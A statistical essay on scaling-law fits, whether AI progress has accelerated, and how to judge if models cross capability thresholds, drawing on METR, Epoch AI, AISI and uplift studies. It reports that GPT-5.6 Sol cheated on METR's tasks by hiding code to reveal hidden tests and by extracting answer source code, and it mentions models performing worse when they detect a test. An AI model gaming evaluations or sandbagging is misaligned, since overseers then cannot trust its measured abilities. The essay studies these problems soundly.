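Some of their other changes had a roughly constant effect. A deeper standard transformer kept an M of about 1.08. Giving repeated groups of layers their own weights, instead of sharing one set, had an advantage of 1.08 at the small end and 1.06 at the large end. Chen and colleagues call that advantage constant, but they call it an exponent improvement when growth's advantage over the same model without growth rises from 1.09 to 1.16. Both conclusions may be right, but saying that an advantage is constant is an exact claim, so it also needs an interval and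 a margin.

They also trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast, so the improvement continued at least that far. However, their M of 1.8 for this budget relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer. If the reducible loss there is about 0.8 and the exponent 0.15, raising M from 1.6 to 1.8 changes the loss by only about 0.014, half the forecast error. Training a standard transformer at the same budget would be a much better test of whether the advantage is growing.

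### Preconditioned optimizers

Ramani and Jain studied a network whose hidden features are random and fixed, so training only solves a linear regression. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions where the data vary a lot and slowly along the others. Preconditioned optimizers rescale the steps to even out these speeds.

For data whose variation the paper treats as typical of natural language, the loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.314 ± 0.023 under the strongest preconditioner and 0.118 ± 0.066 under gradient descent. The ± values are 95% intervals, so a test would easily reject the hypothesis that the two exponents are equal.

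The exponents differ mostly because gradient descent hadn't converged. It ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, and at 5,000 features its loss was still about 86% above the best achievable value. The strongest preconditioner reaches that value by construction, because it solves the regression directly. If gradient descent's excess loss were negligible at 200 features, its growth to 86% would lower the exponent by about 0.19, which is nearly the whole difference. With enough steps, gradient descent would reach essentially the same solution and the difference would disappear. Gradient descent's losses also don't follow a clean power law. A straight line on logarithmic axes explains only 81% of their variation, compared with 99.6% for the preconditioned optimizer.

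Ramani and Jain acknowledge that training was unfinished and describe their exponents as applying to a finite budget. That is fair, since developers have finite budgets too, but developers normally train larger models for more steps, so the result is weak evidence about exponents in practice. In the toy model of the earlier seven-optimizer study, most optimizers had nearly the same exponent once the researchers tuned them for each amount of data.

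The evidence from real language models is mixed. Ramani and Jain cite one team that found a steady compute advantage of about 1.4 for Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW, and another that found the advantage fell from 1.4 at 100 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. If these optimizers had a better exponent than AdamW, their advantage should grow with scale. Ramani and Jain suggest that differences in how well the teams tuned AdamW could change the measured advantage by 0.2 or 0.3, enough to explain much of the disagreement.

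### Filtered text

Ardalani and colleagues trained by far the most models, over 100 for each dataset. They applied filters to web text in sequence and fitted a five-parameter scaling law after each step. In one comparison of five datasets, α ranged from 0.26 to 0.44 and β from 0.16 to 0.23. The recommended number of tokens per parameter differs between the fits by a factor of up to 182 at the scale of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

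These differences bear on the dispute between Liu and Gore, who expect text to change only the coefficients, and Cagnetta and colleagues, who expect it to change the exponent. However, the fits show the same warning signs as the separate optimizer fits. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation is 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. The five irreducible losses lie between 0.05 and 0.50, and the lowest would mean that the text is almost perfectly predictable. An appendix to the paper calls this a collapse of the fitted floor and develops more stable fits.

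Ardalani and colleagues argue that the differences are systematic because the curves for successive filters stay apart on many kinds of test text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same trained models produce all of those curves and any error in training affects every one. The rankings of all 14 filtered datasets by α and β agree only moderately from one test text to another, with average correlations of 0.46 for α and 0.32 for β. For datasets that a language model had rewritten, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.91, so the evidence of a systematic change is stronger for those datasets.

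The exponents also vary between comparisons. For one deduplicated dataset, β is 0.174 in a comparison of compute efficiency and 0.239 in an appendix table. Most of the filters in the first comparison differ in β by less than that.

Forcing all the datasets to share an irreducible loss would make the exponents more stable, as it would for the optimizers, but it's harder to justify for datasets. A model trained only on filtered text may never learn to predict some of the test text, however large it gets, so the irreducible loss can differ between datasets. Bootstrapping the difference in exponents over a range of plausible irreducible losses for each dataset would show whether any of the reported changes remain distinguishable from zero.

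## Has the rate of AI progress changed?

If AI capability has grown at a constant rate, one straight line should fit the whole record, with zero change in slope at any date. The best-known data for testing this exact claim are METR's time horizons. Researchers fit the line to the logarithms of the horizons because the horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

### METR's trend

METR estimates each model's horizon from about eight attempts at each task, and gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues then fitted their trend line only to frontier models, those that were the most capable when they were released.

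OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 11.7 times in 2,253 days, or once every 193 days, which is close to the fitted line's 207 days.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and got a doubling time of 172 days. They judged the difference to be within the margin of error. They had only seven frontier models from 2024 onwards, so they recommended that future work formally test for a change of slope.

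In January 2026, METR reported doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. These periods overlap, so the trend since 2019 also includes the recent models, which improved faster. A test of whether the rate changed should compare models released before a given date with those released after it.

A rough version of that test uses the 15 frontier models listed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), five from before 2024 and ten from May 2024 to November 2025. Time horizons grew by about 1.7 doublings a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes. The table shows how many standard errors separate that rate from the later one, depending on how far individual models scatter around their trend.

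| Data | Later rate, doublings a year | z, if models scatter by half a doubling | z, if they scatter by a full doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 paper, seven later models | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| January 2026, ten later models | 4.1 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Kwa and colleagues were right to be cautious in 2025, and the later data make chance a much less likely explanation. But the calculation wrongly assumes both that someone fixed the break at 2024 in advance and that each model's error is independent.

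### Choosing the break date from the data

A line with one bend has the form

$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

where y is the log horizon, t is the release date, τ is the date of the bend and c is the change in slope. If the researcher fixes τ in advance, an ordinary F-test of c = 0 works, and F is simply z². If the researcher tries every date and keeps the one that fits best, random scatter gets many chances to look like a bend.

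The F-test's usual threshold doesn't account for this search. Counting τ as one more fitted parameter doesn't solve the problem, because τ has no true value if the slope never changed. Suppose that releases are evenly spaced, the size of the scatter is known, and the bend can fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the period. A nominal 5% test can then reject a constant slope up to 19% of the time. To bring this rate back to 5%, the threshold for z has to rise from 1.96 to about 2.5, and somewhat higher with only 15 models.

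Simulation gives the right threshold for a particular dataset. The researcher fits a straight line to the real data, then uses it to generate thousands of artificial histories with the real release dates and realistic errors. For each history, a program finds the best-fitting bend and records F. The p-value is the share of histories in which F is at least as large as in the real data. If the researcher chose the starting year or the benchmark after looking at the results, the simulation must also repeat those choices.

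Most informal reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend bends. One found that a bent line scored better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and that this generally held when a random fifth of the models was removed. But BIC's penalty for extra parameters assumes that each one has a true value, and a break date has none if the trend is straight, so the penalty may be too small. The repeated fits also share most of their models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

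A Bayesian reanalysis placed the bend in early 2024 and gave the bent line 64% of the model weight. The method chooses weights that make the combined predictions as accurate as possible, so the 64% is not the probability that the slope changed. The two curves fitted almost equally well.

Another Bayesian reanalysis compared a straight line, two accelerating curves and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The main dataset begins around the time of the suspected 2024 bend, so the reanalysis is better evidence of how uncertain future progress is than of whether the rate changed.

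### Errors that models share

All models attempt largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set lengthens every horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the slope unchanged, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

Errors that grow with task length do affect the slope. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks nobody had completed, where a researcher guessed the length, the factor was four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably somewhat shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the most capable models. Correcting this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. METR had also just fixed a mistake in its fitting method,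 and the fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The January doubling times predate that fix.

Suppose such an error grew steadily from zero to its full size over the 18 months of recent releases. Removing a 20% error would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to 94 days, a 30% error to 97 days and a 60% error to 113 days, all far below 196.5 days.

Using only frontier models causes another bias. A model joins the frontier if its estimated horizon is longer than all earlier ones, which is more likely when the estimate is too high. If developers release more models, the best of them will tend to look better even if the average model doesn't. With a scatter of half a doubling, the best of ten equally capable models will on average appear half a doubling better than the best of two. Over 18 months, a shift of that size would also make a true doubling time of 97 days look like 89.

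Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the standard model would predict about 60%. A simulation that treats each attempt as independent will therefore make the horizons look too precise. A simulation should instead resample whole families of tasks, use the same resampled tasks for every model, and then select the frontier again.

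### A ratio of 1.95 and a line at 2

Another way to measure progress is to combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.56 units apart on it. The researchers fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models since 2023. The best fit puts the bend in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

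The ratio, calculated from the unrounded slopes, is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration. They give no interval for the ratio, so we can't tell whether the true value is above or below 2. The table shows the interval for different standard errors, assuming the errors in the two slopes are independent. The last column also assumes a nearly flat prior.

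| Standard error of each slope | 95% interval for the ratio | Probability that the ratio exceeds 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.90 to 2.00 | 4% |
| 10% | 1.48 to 2.57 | 43% |
| 25% | 0.98 to 3.90 | 47% |

The reported interval for the slope over the whole period, 0.45 to 0.67, implies a standard error of about 10%. Each part of the bent line has fewer models and covers less time, so its slope is probably less certain. If each slope had a standard error of 25%, the data would be compatible with anything from no acceleration to a nearly fourfold one. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio of the slopes was about 1.7.

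A result above the line would also have been weak evidence of an acceleration. In simulated data with constant progress, the procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real acceleration, a detection would therefore raise the odds of one by a factor of only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

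As an illustration, their formula for converting capability into time horizons gives doubling times of 195 and 100 days for the two slopes, close to METR's 196.5 and 89. The match in days is partly because the formula comes from METR's data, but this kind of conversion can't create the nearly twofold difference between the slopes.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The research organisation fitted each curve to the early data from each of four measures: its own index of many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to write working code. It then used the curves to predict the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

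The first three measures showed acceleration. Two separate lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning-model line started higher and was two to three times as steep. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Dividing models by type avoids searching for a date, but the researchers already knew that reasoning models had performed well. The three measures also overlap, since they concentrate on programming and mathematics. These fields are natural targets for the training methods behind reasoning models because computers can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

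WeirdML V2 isn't strong evidence of a constant rate. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go unnoticed. To support "no change" on this measure, Epoch AI would need an equivalence test of the difference in slope.

Epoch AI tested the rankings by removing observations and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. It calls this method approximate, not a formal test. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

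Fitting a bent line without a jump can date a change too early. This could explain why the timing seems to conflict with Ho and colleagues' result, since April 2024 is about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. With Ho and colleagues' slopes, a jump of only 0.14 units and a change of slope, both in September, would make the two lines cross in April. A jump of that size is plausible because they estimate a gap of 0.35 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

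### A curve that levels off

Two of Epoch AI's eight curves could have bent towards slower growth, but none levels off gradually. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which does, to METR's time horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. They found that growth had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-shaped curve, but reported that its steepest point lay far in the future.

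Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours their curve because they fitted it to minimise squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in the horizons' logarithms. They acknowledge that the figures are therefore not directly comparable. Using squared errors in the horizons also gives early models almost no influence. A 10% error in o3's horizon produces a squared error of 121 squared minutes, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's produces 0.09.

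Later results are a better test. An S-shaped curve is steepest at half its ceiling. The longest horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours on the task set that Ge and colleagues used, so their curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. METR had changed some of its tasks, and its intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, but even six hours would be above that ceiling.

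Ge and colleagues also offer a more detailed model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies a model's basic capability by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-shaped curve. Growth can then keep looking exponential as new technologies arrive one after another, until the last one levels off. They estimated that growth in basic capability peaked in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. The second date was more than six months after their last data point, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

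### Constant on which scale?

The exact claim also depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress. METR treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficult each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and fitting a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time a person needs. They found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

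Suppose, for example, that ability grows by two units a year, and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. The horizon then doubles every six months until it reaches two minutes, doubles another 3.9 times in about six months, and then returns to its old pace, even though ability grows at a constant rate throughout. If the horizon had instead kept doubling every six months, progress in ability would have slowed to a quarter of its usual rate for about two years.

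This doesn't explain the acceleration in METR's data, because METR's method assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time, so its estimates don't reflect the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that their own measure of ability, once shifted and stretched to the same scale, matches the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). A bend in METR's trend is therefore also a bend in estimated ability. Their revised horizons differ most from METR's for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty could be unusually flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the current set.

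They also found that using a single steepness for all models' success curves predicted held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 scores than fitting a separate steepness for each model, as METR does. METR found the same in its own comparison. With a shared steepness, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must have the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues' separate fits gave doubling times of 204 and 207 days. As with shared exponents, better predictions don't prove that every model's curve is equally steep.

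### A spike on "no change"

To give "no change" a probability, a researcher would need to put some prior probability on exactly c = 0 (a spike), spread the rest over the possible sizes of a change (a slab), and set a prior for the date of the change. None of these analyses does this. The table illustrates such a test with METR's January figures, fixing the break at the start of 2024 and centring the slab on zero.

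| Slab width, in doublings a year | Evidence against no change, scatter of half a doubling | Evidence against no change, scatter of a full doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | About 12,000 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | Over 100 million to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 3 | Over 100 million to 1 | 55 to 1 |

The assumed scatter matters more here than the slab width. The huge ratios also ignore shared errors, so nobody should take them literally.

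The evidence weakens further because a Bayesian averages over the possible dates of the break instead of picking the best one. If only a sixth of the prior probability lies near 2024, and a break at any other date fits no better than a straight line, the 27 to 1 ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

There is also little reason to believe the rate was ever exactly constant. Growth depends on computing power, training methods and investment, and no theory predicts that their combined effect stays the same, whereas Liu and Gore's theory does predict an exponent of 1/3. The spike can therefore at best represent changes too small to matter.

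We can use a forecast to decide which changes in the doubling time are too small to matter. Kwa and colleagues calculate that going from o1's 39-minute horizon to a horizon of one working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. A forecaster who can tolerate a six-month error in that forecast can tolerate an error of about 23 days in the doubling time. METR's estimates for the whole period and for the period since 2024 differ by more than 100 days.

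## Has a model crossed a fixed capability threshold?

A claim about a capability threshold is one-sided, so p-values and Bayesian probabilities often agree about it.

### Why a line rarely needs a spike

In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987), Casella and Roger Berger answered James Berger and Sellke's criticism of p-values. They considered priors that are symmetric around the line, never rise with distance from it, and put no spike of probability on it. If the estimate is above the line and its errors follow a bell curve, the lowest posterior probability that any such prior can give to "at or below the line" is exactly the one-sided p-value.

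The table below illustrates this with an estimate 1.645 standard errors above the line, which gives a one-sided p-value of 5%. The middle column uses a bell-curve prior centred on the line. The last column uses the same prior, except that the half below the line is all placed exactly on the line.

| Width of the prior, in standard errors | Probability of "not above", no spike | Probability of "not above", half the prior on the line |
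| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 29% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 33% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 58% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 93% |

As the prior gets wider, the probability of "not above" approaches the p-value if the prior has no spike at the threshold. If it has one, the probability approaches one, as in the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Casella and Berger show that moving the lower half of the prior onto the threshold favours "not above" as much as possible, because an estimate above the threshold is closer to it than to any value below it. They doubt that any prior with a spike can be impartial.

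The agreement depends on the prior. A narrow prior gives 12% instead of 5%, and a prior that favours one side will move the answer further. If the only requirement is that the prior gives each side half the probability, the lowest possible value is zero.

A spike needs a reason to expect one particular value. People choose capability thresholds, and there is no reason to expect a model's true ability to equal the number they chose. There can be a reason to expect zero uplift, where uplift is the increase in what people can do with a model compared with what they can do without it. If a model refuses every relevant request, or only repeats what a search engine would find, its uplift could be zero or too small to matter. A spike at zero is then reasonable, although testing for zero uplift is different from testing whether uplift is above the threshold.

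### Three and six successes in ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

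Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is a success rate of one half, although AISI set no such threshold. Under a uniform prior, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any tests. The sceptical prior below is a uniform prior updated on two failures.

| Prior | Probability of a rate above 1/2, before testing | After 3 in 10 | After 6 in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 50% | 11% | 73% |
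| Sceptical | 12.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Half on exactly 1/2, the rest uniform | 25% | 5% | 22% |

The sceptic and the person with the uniform prior disagree about the newer checkpoint, as we should expect from ten attempts. The last row is harder to defend because, after six successes, it gives a 69% probability to a success rate of exactly one half, a value nobody had reason to expect.

After six successes, the one-sided p-value for "at most one half" is 38%, while the claim's posterior probability under a uniform prior is 27%. The two differ because there are few possible results. Counting only half the probability of exactly six successes lowers the p-value to 27% as well.

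The choice of threshold matters more than the choice between the first two priors. An attacker who can retry unnoticed doesn't need a 50% success rate, because even at 30%, four independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success. If the threshold were 10%, then under the uniform prior the April result would already imply a 98% probability that the model is above it.

### A horizon above 16 hours

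On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours.

We can turn the interval into a probability by assuming that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The middle of the interval is then 21.6 hours, and the standard error is 0.476 in natural logarithms. Sixteen hours is 0.63 standard errors below the middle, so the probability of a horizon above 16 hours is about 74%.

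This calculation treats the interval as if it came from a nearly flat prior. Someone who expected about 12 hours from earlier models, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 32, would get 52% after combining that expectation with the interval. The calculation also assumes a bell curve, but METR gets its intervals by resampling tasks, and the results need not be symmetric, even on a logarithmic scale. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR warned that the error, usually about a factor of two in each direction, is larger for recent models because they succeed at most of the available tasks.

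A test that is too easy to distinguish 25 hours from 50 can still provide some evidence about whether a model has crossed a 16-hour threshold. But that evidence comes from a few long tasks, and a different set of tasks could easily change the answer.

### When cheating counts as success

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating matters far more than sampling error. METR (2026) detected more cheating in its June 2026 evaluation of the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

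METR calculated the horizon with three treatments of those attempts. The last column is again an illustration, using the end points of each interval.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Probability above 16 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 41% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 97% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Far above the line |

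If we use 11.3 hours as the median in the first row instead of the middle of the interval, the 41% falls to 29%. Switching from the first treatment to the second multiplies the odds of being above the line by more than 40. Switching between a flat prior and one centred on 12 hours, as we did earlier, changed those odds by a factor of less than three, so no reasonable prior can make up for not knowing how to score the data.

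Scoring cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have managed the real work without the shortcut. Scoring it as success overstates the ability to do the work, though it may be the right choice for someone worried about a model that reaches its goal by any means. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Closing the loopholes and running those tasks again would solve the problem.

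METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### A biology trial with nine successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

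In the group with access to language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The one-sided p-value for an improvement was 0.76. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some improvement.

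If we assume, for illustration, that the logarithm of the uplift follows a normal distribution with the same interval, there is a 13% probability that the uplift is above a threshold of 2. The trial therefore makes a doubling unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

To test "no uplift at all", the prior needs a spike at a ratio of exactly 1. With a slab in which the ratio typically differs from 1 by a factor of two in either direction, the Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of no uplift. If the slab allows only improvements, it is 1.1 against no uplift. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the uplift is exactly zero. Hong and colleagues' 85.5% doesn't contradict this, because their continuous prior gave zero probability to a ratio of exactly 1.

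If the spike and the two-sided slab are given even prior odds, adding the spike also lowers the probability of an uplift above 2 from 13% to 3%. Anyone who uses the smaller number should be prepared to argue that zero uplift was as likely as not before the trial.

The trial's main weakness is its low completion rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result was therefore 64% likely if the models doubled the odds and about 95% likely if they made no difference, so on its own it favours no effect over a doubling by only 1.5 to 1.

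### Who has to prove what?

When the interval around an estimate contains the threshold, the evidence neither shows that the model exceeds the threshold nor rules it out. For example, the time horizon of Mythos Preview has not been shown to exceed 16 hours, but METR cannot rule out that it does. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants safeguards if they are required only when a model is shown to exceed the threshold, but shifts to whoever wants to go without them if they are required until that possibility is ruled out.

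The choice should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm means treating a model as above the line when it isn't, and we can set its cost at 1. A miss means treating it as below the line when it is above, at a cost of k. If P is the probability that the model is above the line, the expected cost of acting is 1 − P and the expected cost of not acting is kP. Acting is cheaper when

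$$kP>1-P\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

The developer should act once P exceeds 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or once P exceeds 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

With a nearly flat prior, waiting until a one-sided test at the usual 5% level shows that the model is above the line means waiting until P reaches 95%. Under the rule, that makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Requiring a test at the same level to show that the model is below the line makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

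*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how much evidence a developer needs before deploying a model. If a miss is k times as bad as a delay, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall to 1/k. For example, if the odds start even and k is 100, the test results must favour "safe" by 100 to 1.

Here is how costly a miss would have to be to justify acting in the cases above, using the illustrative probabilities:

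| Claim | Probability | Act if a miss costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April checkpoint succeeds over half the time, uniform prior | 11% | 7.8 false alarms |
| The same, sceptical prior | 5% | 21 false alarms |
| May checkpoint succeeds over half the time, uniform prior | 73% | 0.4 false alarms |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon exceeds 16 hours, cheating as failure | 41% | 1.5 false alarms |
| Uplift on a typical biology task exceeds 2 | 13% | 6.6 false alarms |

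Many people would say that missing a dangerous capability is more than ten times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. They should then add safeguards in every row except the second, where the decision depends on how far above ten they put the ratio. This assumes that danger begins at each threshold, which nobody has claimed for these thresholds.

The rule is simple because it allows only two actions and assigns the same loss to every miss. A model far above a line may do much more damage than one just above it, and a developer can also run more tests or add some of the safeguards. To account for this, the developer has to average the loss from each option over the range of plausible abilities. The decision still depends on the losses rather than on a fixed significance level.

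### Buffers and statistical power

A developer who accepts the cost rule can turn it into a safety buffer, which is a trigger set below the real line. With a nearly flat prior and bell-curve errors, P exceeds 1/(1 + k) when the estimate is above

$$c-s\,z_k,\qquad z_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k}{1+k}\right)$$

where c is the line, s is the standard error and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. The buffer is therefore s × z_k. For a 16-hour line and the standard error of 0.476 from the Mythos Preview interval, the triggers would be:

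| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Buffer, in standard errors | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 16 hours |
| 4 | 0.84 | 10.7 hours |
| 9 | 1.28 | 8.7 hours |
| 99 | 2.33 | 5.3 hours |

This buffer covers only measurement error at the time of the test, but models also improve between tests. If horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2024, and the tests are 89 days apart, each trigger has to be halved again. AISI's results show why testing each new release isn't enough. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one under the same model name, and under the uniform prior there is a 90% probability that its true success rate was higher.

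METR's closest equivalent to a buffer is a judgement about future models. METR concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. It then judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, to be such an incremental improvement. This judgement leaves room for growth, but it is harder to check whether an improvement is incremental than whether a model has passed a fixed number.

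The more precise a test is, the smaller the buffer it needs. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that in studies of harmful uplift, missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift. If the result isn't significant, they recommend an equivalence test.

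The required trial size depends heavily on where the threshold is set. If 6.6% of people succeed without a language model, a standard approximation gives about 44 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift and about 440 to detect a twofold one. Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77, which were large enough to test a fivefold threshold but far too small to test a twofold one. Their pooled interval excludes a fivefold uplift.

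Power also depends on how well the evaluators bring out a model's abilities. Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds with 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one. If the campaign instead succeeded with 85% of incapable models, perhaps because the scoring was too lenient, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. The evidence would be weaker still if the tested model performed worse when it detected a test, because the control would make the campaign look more effective than it is.

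### From the test to the real ability

Policies set thresholds for abilities in the world, while evaluators measure scores on tests. More data can't close that gap. If s is the error in the test score and g is the uncertainty about how the score relates to the real ability, the total error is

$$\sqrt{s^2+g^2}$$

More attempts or participants reduce s but leave g unchanged.

In the horizon example, if the horizon for real work could be anywhere from a tenth of METR's to ten times METR's (95% range), the probability that it exceeds 16 hours falls from 74% to 59%. A known bias can have a larger effect. If real horizons are typically half as long as measured ones, with a 95% range of a factor of three either way, the probability falls to 30%.

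AISI's simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The token budget, however, made the test harder, since attempts ended at 100 million tokens and AISI expects that models would do better with more.

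Hong and colleagues' trial also has biases in both directions. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so their tasks were easier than a real project would be. But the models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants who had them never uploaded an image to them. More skilled users, or users with newer models, might benefit more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

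Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks before using it to stand in for a dangerous one. They suggest requiring that the harmless task's results explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the similar tasks. This standard is modest, because at exactly a quarter the typical prediction error is still 87% as large as it would be without those results. The value of g would therefore remain large.

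### How Anthropic judges its thresholds

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, use different burdens of proof for different thresholds. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5 as having this ability. The corresponding safeguards are already in place, so a false alarm would do little harm, and acting makes sense even if the probability is low.

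Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for help with new kinds of weapons. Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was still stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance beyond the company's most capable model.

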